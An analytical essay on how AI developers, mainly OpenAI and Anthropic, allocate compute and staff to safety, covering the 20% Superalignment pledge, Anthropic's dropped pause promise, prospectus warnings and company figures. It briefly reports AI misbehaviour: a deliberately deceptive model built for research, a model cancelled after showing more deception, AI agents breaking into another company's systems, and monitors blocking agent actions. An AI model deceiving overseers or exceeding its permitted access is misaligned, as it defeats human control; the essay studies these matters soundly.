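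The weapons laboratories argued that they needed tests to keep weapons safe and reliable, and some AI developers make a similar argument about capability research. Anthropic has held since its early days that a company can't lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In 2023, for example, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning an experiment that required a model capable enough to deceive. He planned to make a deliberately deceptive version of the company's model, Claude, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception.

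Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his strategy a "race to the top" in an October 2026 exchange that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. The idea is that a company raises the standard for everyone else by showing that it can build AI responsibly. Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. The underlying assumption is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so if a careful company drops back, a less careful one will lead.

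Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Calvin's list of complaints included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic dropping its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. He also quoted the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the compute deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his September call for the industry to slow down, and that Anthropic had needed to change the policy for flexibility. He accepted that the company had handled some of the other items badly.

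The argument that safety requires being in the lead has no obvious stopping point, because it would make each new data centre, and each decision not to slow down, a safety measure. It also makes a sincere safety strategy hard to distinguish from the usual defence of core work, since both lead to the same spending. Halperin would expect members of any organisation to believe that its main activity serves the wider good, though the belief may still be true.

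A better test is whether a leading developer ever gives up some of its lead for safety. Amodei's best evidence is Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic had in February 2026 but didn't make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks waiting probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. The delay was a real sacrifice, but it applied to a release, and a company can continue capability research while a finished model waits. Amodei's call for a slower pace was similarly narrow. Ten days later, Anthropic released another model, Opus 5.5, and explained that the call concerned models able to fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

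It also matters how far behind a company could fall before its safety research suffered. A developer six months behind the leader still has models as good as the leader's were six months ago, which should be enough for many experiments but not for studying dangers that have only just appeared. Mowshowitz adds that opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard one thinks it is to make AI safe. Its strategy looks good if excellent execution and real concern for safety would be enough, but being the most careful company in the race won't help much if the problem is much harder than that.

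### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed for potential investors on 26 October. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with those of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows them to give up some profit for safety, but it doesn't specify how much money or compute safety should receive.

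Much of the filing's safety discussion is about automated AI research, in which models help to build their successors. Anthropic warns that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), and that progress could become too fast, going "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). In an amended version of 2 November, the company added that it had failed to anticipate past accelerations in its development. It said that none of its current models had crossed its threshold for greatly accelerated progress, but that internal projections showed one might do so soon. It doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to develop frontier models without substantial human oversight, even if that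 becomes technically possible. The Romanian news site Ziare.com relays these passages from TechCrunch in *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*.

However, Anthropic's statements about competition describe pressure to keep developing new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or building AI that improves AI, the core of the business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. He also concludes that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warnings that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, and that the big cloud companies it depends on for computing also compete with it. Axadle's *Anthropic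 Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* quotes a draft that Reuters saw in September, in which the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in the same draft Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, and said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

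Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that safeguards may fall behind is not a forecast or a plan. The company's stated strategy is more informative, because the company is using it to raise money. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. In Halperin's terms, automated research now looks like part of Anthropic's essence. A directive to limit that research would therefore probably meet more resistance than one to enlarge the safety team, regardless of how much money each involved.

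### Which source of safety compute is cheaper

With a fixed stock of chips, extra compute for safety research has to come from capability research or from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a model to find out which source leaves customers better off for the same reduction in risk. His results follow from assumptions, many of them borrowed or invented for illustration, and he says the results aren't estimates of real risk.

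The model has one laboratory, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. At that split, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of a permanent loss of human control on the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the stock of compute doubles every six months.

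Research speed depends on the square root of the compute that goes into it. If the laboratory halved its capability research share, it would work at about 71% of its former pace and finish 4.1 months later. Half of what the laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the rest also follows a square root, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger:

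danger per month = (risk of staying at this capability level + risk per step × speed of advance) × *e*^(−safety knowledge)

The cumulative hazard *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also keeps the laboratory at each dangerous level for longer. It also delays better models and the day when capability research finishes and frees its half of the chips. If those chips can serve customers immediately, customers lose a lot from the delay, because they wait longer for their share of the compute to rise from 45% to 95%. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, customers lose much less.

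Gan compares the sources at an allocation where safety has 14.8% of the compute and customers have 35.2%. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety, with customers' losses measured on an index he constructed.

| Where the extra point comes from | Cut in *H* | Customers' loss | Cut in *H* per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
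| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

In both cases, taking compute from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than taking it from customers, but it is the better trade-off only when customers would have little use for the freed chips. If the customer share after capability research ends is above 63.5%, taking compute from customers is the better trade-off.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, taking compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever customers could do with the chips, because the laboratory then loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. The figure is even more sensitive to how quickly extra service loses its value. Replacing the square root in the value of services with a fourth root raises the break-even point to 240%, so the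 compute should always come from capability research. A power of three-quarters lowers it to 43%, and the compute should come from customers even if they could never use the freed chips. The more compute customers would have to give up, the stronger the case for taking it from research, because customers lose more with each further point as their share shrinks.

By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 and 73% in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. The 2026 figure would make capability research the cheaper source of compute. But it includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so research's share could be below the 64% threshold. Gan also cites an estimate that research took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, which would make customers the cheaper source if they could use the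 freed chips.

Acting early also reduces risk more in the model. If customers give up a constant share, the assumed chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If they give up the same total amount of service but mostly near the start, it falls to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. When the starting chance is 25%, giving up service mostly near the start lowers it to 14%. These figures all depend on safety research being productive, which Gan built in by fitting the model to a guess about how much a 12-month pause would help. If safety research were a tenth as productive, taking compute from capability research would reduce danger by less than taking it from customers, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra learning. A regulator who had to fix the shares in advance could also lose up to 5.9 percentage points of risk reduction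 by not knowing whether safety research advances capability too.

Gan's model lets a laboratory fall up to 12 months behind its original schedule, because Gan assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up. In his main scenarios, even the policies that cut capability research most delay the laboratory by no more than five and a half months. On these assumptions, a leader could give up some of its lead and stay ahead, although the model leaves out how a rival would respond.

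It also assumes that the laboratory carries out whatever allocation a regulator chooses, without internal resistance. Gan quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company as "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it has. He infers that the company values using compute for research above the revenue that compute would bring from customers. If he is right, Anthropic's managers would defend research compute hardest, even though it is the cheaper source on the company's 2026 accounts. If they were told to find more compute for safety but not where to find it, they would probably take it from customers or from the next delivery of chips.

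## Case reports: what happened to particular promises

OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 is the best-documented case of a developer promising compute for safety. The pledge specified an amount, and people who knew the team that expected to receive the compute later talked to journalists. For most other promises, the public record consists of a resignation letter, a rewritten policy or a single news story.

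### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the pledge when it set up its Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). They hoped to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and run it on vast amounts of compute, so the team depended on chips more than many other safety researchers did.

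According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Other members came from elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI was advertising for more. A headcount would therefore have combined existing alignment staff, people moved from other work and new hires, so compute was the clearer measure.

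OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI divided its chips among teams in a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but executives routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

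The team still produced some work. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and it gave outside researchers millions of dollars in grants (BTW Media, *OpenAI created a team to control 'superintelligent' AI*). One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike said much the same under his own name after he resigned in May 2024, adding that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

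Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team may have lost compute more because of Sutskever's part in the power struggle than because of its research subject. If the other source is right, Sutskever couldn't get the publicly pledged compute into the quarterly budget even when he was a chief scientist in good standing.

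When Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI told the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, that it would reassign them within the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted more rigorous testing of models under development. Kahn took this to mean less emphasis on theoretical work about future models. Some of the team's resources may therefore have gone to a different kind of safety work, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

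### What 20% could have meant

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate this. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplied 100 units of compute a year. The table shows how much compute safety research would have received under each reading, first from that total and then after it had tripled to 300 units. The last row is a looser reading, in which the promised amount grows with the company.

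| Reading | Units a year | Share of 100 units | Share of 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 20% in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 20% in all, mostly in year four | 1 for three years, then 17 | 1%, then 17% | 0.3%, then 5.7% |
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20, rising to 60 | 20% | 20% |

The words "to date" rule out the last reading, but many people seem to have read the pledge in roughly that way. The South China Morning Post, for example, omitted those words when it reported the pledge, and a year later US senators asked OpenAI about "20 percent of its computing resources". "Secured" is also unclear. If it covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the 20 percent applied to more computing power than the company was running in July 2023.

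Tripling is a realistic assumption. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Twenty units a year would be about 2.1% of the 2025 total, and 5 units about 0.5%. OpenAI could therefore keep a promise that most people remember as a fifth of its compute by using a very small share of it.

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had actually received 1–2% of the company's compute. Whether that fell short of the promise, and by how much, depends on the total used to calculate the percentage. If the total was the original 100 units, the team got one or two units a year, less than half of the five that even the 5% reading required. If it was 300 units, the team got between three and six, and five would have been enough. But the team closed after ten months, and the total was probably well below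 300 for most of that time. At 150 units, 1–2% comes to between 1.5 and 3 units a year, which is still less than five.

Based on the reporting so far, OpenAI broke its promise if that meant giving this team 20% a year, and probably if it meant 5% a year. If it meant 20% by the end of the fourth year, the deadline is July 2027. A promise that lets a company deliver almost everything at the end doesn't constrain its budget until then. By May 2024, the people most likely to insist on delivery had left.

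### Which work the pledge covered

In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. The letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, asked whether the company would honour the 20% commitment and, if so, what steps it was taking or, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. OpenAI answered that it continued to uphold the commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI did not have to give one.

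OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this in a public post that NDTV reproduced. If he is right, what Kahn's sources said about Superalignment's chips could be accurate and still not show that OpenAI broke the commitment.

The original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety in general. It also described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, bias and other risks. By 2024 the company was counting AI safety in general towards the pledge and had replaced the four years with a "multi-year period".

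Under the wider definition, OpenAI could count work it was already doing towards the pledge. Suppose it already used 10 of its 100 units of compute a year to make its current products safe. On the 5% reading, that work would satisfy the pledge twice over, even if Superalignment received no chips. On the 20% reading, it would cover half. This kind of relabelling only requires the company to widen the category that the promise refers to, not to rename any project.

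OpenAI could settle much of the argument by stating how much compute it had secured in July 2023, which reading of its promise it intended, and how many chip-hours each safety project has used since. The answer to the senators contained none of these figures.

### Departures and dissolved teams

Superalignment's end was part of a larger loss of safety staff at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo worked there on the dangers of very capable AI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) and that only about 16 were left by August. Those who had left included the cofounder John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work from Leike three months earlier.

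This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on what he counted as that kind of work. It is still useful, because many of the people who left have been publicly named and OpenAI could have disputed the total. It indicates that the company lost nearly half of its experienced people in a field where few others could replace them. But it doesn't establish that OpenAI decided to spend less on safety, since people can leave a team that has unfilled posts. It is even weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because Leike and Schulman both went to do alignment research at Anthropic.

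OpenAI has since dissolved at least two other teams with related tasks. It broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small group it had formed in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission. Some staff from both teams moved to other teams. Reassigned researchers may continue the same work, but they no longer have a team that can request its own compute at the next quarterly meeting. Closing a team is therefore better evidence about the company's internal priorities than about how many people work on safety.

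### Shorter tests before release

Other insiders have complained about having too little time for testing. In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A year later the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests of one model, GPT-4o, into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it hadn't cut corners.

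In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days for tests that used to take months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI responded that it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests.

Running 10,000 questions through a model overnight with a program takes less time than having experts type them in, though it may use more compute. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

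OpenAI hadn't promised a minimum number of days for testing, so it could keep its commitment to test while allowing less and less time. For such a commitment to protect testing time, a developer would have to state a minimum duration, or at least publish how long each outside group had with the final version of a model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omits this unilateral promise. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk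 reports.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while its rivals raced ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also gave practical reasons: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little to regulate AI, and no company could reach the security required at the highest thresholds without help from others.

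Anthropic could have learned the practical reasons by applying the policy. Competition is less convincing as a new reason, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. The policy's 2024 version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. A promise to pause that no longer applies when a rival continues gives outsiders little assurance during a race, when they would most want to rely on it.

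Anthropic withdrew the promise openly and explained why, which is more than OpenAI did with its 20% promise. As far as outsiders know, no budget changed that day, because the company had never paused training under the old policy. It gave up a promise that might have delayed its schedule later. The timing fits the earlier observation that conditional promises are most vulnerable as the condition approaches, since Anthropic already had the first of its Mythos models that month. Yet it then kept Mythos from general release until June, with no promise to pause in force. If it would have done so with or without the old promise, that promise may have added less than its supporters hoped.

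### A resignation over culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the end of September 2026, after three and a half years there. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's culture was broken and that rules alone wouldn't fix it.

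Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he thinks this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. One of his examples was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He wants developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

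Two of his remarks bear on resources. He said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. The company could check this against its personnel files, but a headcount of safety staff would not show it. He also said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy with current models that it had little time for anything deeper, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which cites Business Insider. Even a fully staffed safety team can spend all its time preparing the next launch.

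In an interview with Ezra Klein that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson called alignment a problem of science, not engineering, and said the difficulty is that nobody knows how to do it, not a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, even keeping the 20% promise in full might have provided little protection, although research is also how anyone would learn to do it.

According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely. Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called the core of Robinson's critique correct and said that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient. Another employee, who posts as "roon", defended iterative deployment as a massive success. He argued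 that if scaling models much further has now turned out to be too dangerous, that lesson came from iterative deployment.

### Promises that developers kept

In 2023, OpenAI told the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities and risks of its major new models. It largely kept that promise, and Robinson oversaw a dozen of these reports. There was at least one disputed exception, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

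OpenAI also kept some of the promises it made to the senators and the public in the summer of 2024. Altman said the company was arranging to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. The institute announced an agreement that August and, with its British counterpart, tested the model o1 before its full release in December. OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised it.

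Anthropic kept a more expensive promise in May 2025. It had promised to apply stricter safeguards to any model that might substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It couldn't rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with those safeguards. They included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers on some models. Few safety commitments have a published recurring cost. However, about a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against some of its own employees.

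A recent case may also belong here. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and had shown more deception. The company thereby gave up whatever a finished flagship would have earned, though it released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a day later. From the outside it is hard to say whether the Preparedness Framework forced this decision or whether OpenAI would have shelved an unreliable product anyway. (The pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic announced during 2026 raise the same difficulty.)

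Most of these promises required a company to spend staff time, grant access, accept modestly higher running costs or forgo the revenue from one release. None required one research team to hand a large block of chips to another. This fits both Brunsson's view that organisations reliably carry out decisions that are simple and easy to control and the expectation that core work is the hardest to cut. But there are few cases, and almost all come from two companies that get unusually heavy press coverage. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have kept or broken similar promises without anyone writing about it.

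### How far to trust insiders

Outside management, only insiders can describe an allocation decision. No published figure could have shown that OpenAI had a flex budget or who turned down the requests. Kahn's sources are probably reliable on such matters, because they agreed with one another and because Leike described the same shortage under his own name.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because six people who know one small team may all be repeating what its leaders told them. They also saw only their own part of the budget. Compute was scarce throughout OpenAI, and most teams presumably had requests refused. To show that the company treated safety worse than other work, one would need to know how often it refused product teams' requests, and only someone with access to the whole budget would know that.

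Anonymity makes such gaps harder to fill, since readers can't find out what job a source held or whom they had quarrelled with. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous. They told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred departing employees from even mentioning the clause that silenced them. The public therefore probably heard too little from critics before May 2024, and some of the increase in complaints since then may be due to the end of those agreements rather than a decline in safety. Confidentiality still limits what insiders can prove. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and a compute log would surely count as sensitive.

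People who leave also differ from people who stay. If ten members of a team of 30 think the company neglects safety, and half of them resign while a fifth of the others leave for ordinary reasons, critics will make up five of the nine leavers (56%) and five of the 21 who remain (24%). The original proportion was 33%, so a journalist who spoke only to leavers would overstate the discontent, and one who spoke only to current staff would understate it. Statements deserve more weight when the two groups agree, as Robinson and Achiam did about safety engineering, and when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no particular reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's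 *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so his letter is not evidence about the policy.

Employees who leave AI developers have their own interests. Some join competitors, and Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his. Those who resign publicly deny accusations that they are part of a coordinated campaign. These possible motives justify checking their claims but not dismissing them. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he believed he would lose his shares, so he at least had no financial reason to exaggerate.

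Selective news coverage is the hardest source of error to correct. Suppose developers keep 80 out of 100 promises, and journalists report half of the broken ones but only one in 20 of the kept ones. The public would hear about ten broken promises and four kept ones, and might conclude that developers break 71% of their promises when they actually break 20%. Nobody has compiled a full list of safety commitments and their outcomes, so these cases can show how a promise fails inside a company but not how often promises fail.

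## What the companies' own figures show

Only a company can count all its chips, though insiders can describe particular decisions, such as a manager refusing a request for chips. In 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of the share of its research compute that went to safety, and OpenAI published a cost for its new safety monitoring. Both companies also reported moving staff and holding back training. Some of these numbers are more exact than anything former employees have supplied, but the companies chose what to count and when.

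### Anthropic's week in July

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a single week, from 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluation tests as examples of safety work. Soni reports that the safety share was about 12% within the research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it had classed work that served safety and capability equally as capability work.

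Soni and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, both give the 12% as safety's share of AI-led research, but some other news reports got it wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* presented it as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". That replaces research compute with all of the company's computing, and safety monitoring is a much narrower activity than safety work.

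Read correctly, the two percentages limit how Anthropic can have divided its research compute. If AI-led research used a share *a* of the total, then:

6% = *a* × 12% + (1 − *a*) × safety share of all other research

| AI-led share of research compute (*a*) | Safety share of all other research | AI-led part of all safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

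AI-led research therefore can't have used much more than half of the research compute that week, because safety would otherwise have received more than 6% overall. Anthropic also said that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, but this doesn't give us *a*, because it is a share of the work rather than of compute, and it covers a different month. A task that takes a person a week may use very little compute.

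Chan and colleagues asked whether automation speeds up progress in capability research more than in safety research. Anthropic's 12% measures only an input to research, and it may not mean that the company's AI agents favour safety. Large training runs use an enormous amount of compute. If people still direct those runs, they count towards the work that AI doesn't lead and lower the safety share of that work. Leaving the largest runs out of both groups would make the comparison fairer.

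### How much compute 6% is

The 6% is a share of research compute, which is only part of total compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $8.9 billion, according to its prospectus. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. The rest includes research and other internal uses. Safety research received about 4% of all compute if research took two-thirds of the total, and 3% if research took half.

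Neither figure is likely to include the classifiers that screen customers' conversations, because these run on customer traffic. Amodei said that for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. If that were true of every model, and serving customers took a third of all compute, the classifiers would add another 1.7 percentage points. Anthropic may therefore spend a good deal on safety that its research figure doesn't include.

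In dollars the amount is large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, or about $760 million in an average week. With research taking between half and two-thirds of that, safety research would have used $23–30 million of compute in a week, equivalent to $1.2–1.6 billion a year. In 2023 the whole company spent $433 million on compute. So 6% of the research compute in 2026 probably cost around three times as much as everything Anthropic ran three years earlier. (This is a rough estimate. Spending was rising during the quarter, so a week in July would have cost somewhat less than the average, and a dollar bought less computing in 2023.)

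Total spending grows about fourfold a year, so Anthropic would have to quadruple its safety compute every year to keep the share at 6%. If a snapshot in July 2027 showed a share of 4.5%, critics could correctly report that the share had fallen by a quarter, and Anthropic could correctly report that its safety compute had tripled.

### What the snapshot can and can't be compared with

The 6% figure covers a single week, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it can't show whether the safety share changed. It also can't show whether Anthropic kept a promise, because the company had made none about that share. But it could serve as a baseline. The week came before Anthropic moved engineers to security in August, before Amodei called for a slower industry in September, and before the company delayed its next training runs. If Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same definitions,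 outsiders will be able to compare the share before and after these events.

Even then, a higher share might not mean more safety work. Suppose in July the first stage of training new models used 40 of every 100 units of research compute and safety used 6. If Anthropic then stopped that training and used those chips to serve customers, research would use 60 units and the safety share would rise to 10%, even though safety researchers had no more compute than before. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down. Readers would need the number of chip-hours as well as the percentage to interpret that shift.

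Dual-purpose work leaves some room for relabelling. Anthropic's rule counts ties as capability, but a project that a reviewer thinks leans slightly towards safety can presumably still count as safety. A company under pressure to raise its safety share could encourage reviewers to see more projects that way without changing the written rule. For this reason, Westover and Sheffield want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would largely agree on how to apply it. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That suits their aim of limiting capability research, but it would measure safety effort poorly, because a researcher can spend a month studying a small model on a handful of chips.

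Monitoring is harder to classify. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and it screened every action before an agent carried it out. The monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. If Anthropic counts this screening as safety work, safety's share of its resources will rise whenever it gives more capability research to agents that need heavy screening. The screening may be valuable, but it would be growing because the work it covers was growing.

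### What OpenAI has said about its compute

OpenAI has published less about how it divides its compute. After the company slowed its training in August 2026, Altman told TIME that the decision had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to the newsletter The Deep View. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5–10% of compute had moved to safety. That range can't be compared with Anthropic's 6% until the total, the starting point and the period are known.

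An invented example shows how much these details matter. A developer has 1,000 units of compute and uses 500 for research, including 30 for safety.

| What "5–10%" might mean | Safety compute afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gained 5–10% of all compute | 80–130 | +50 to +100 |
| Safety gained 5–10% of research compute | 55–80 | +25 to +50 |
| Safety now has 5–10% of research compute | 25–50 | −5 to +20 |

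The last reading is the least natural, because saying that compute had "moved" would normally describe a gain. It is still the easiest to confuse with the others in an interview, and on that reading safety could have lost compute. The choice between the first two matters less, because the first is less than twice as large as the second if more than half of OpenAI's compute goes to research. Chen said in February that long-term, foundational research accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

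The amount of compute a company moves depends far more on how long the change lasts than on whether the share is 5% or 10%. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Moving 5–10% of that for a full year would amount to $2.5–5 billion, but moving it for two weeks would amount to only about $100–190 million. The year-long move would be a major change in the company's priorities, while the two-week move could be a response to a bad month.

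OpenAI has been more specific about monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that OpenAI estimated its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. Its effect on OpenAI's total compute use depends on how much of the company's work is monitored. Monitoring would add 5% to the total if the monitored jobs used a quarter of the company's compute, and 10% if they used half.

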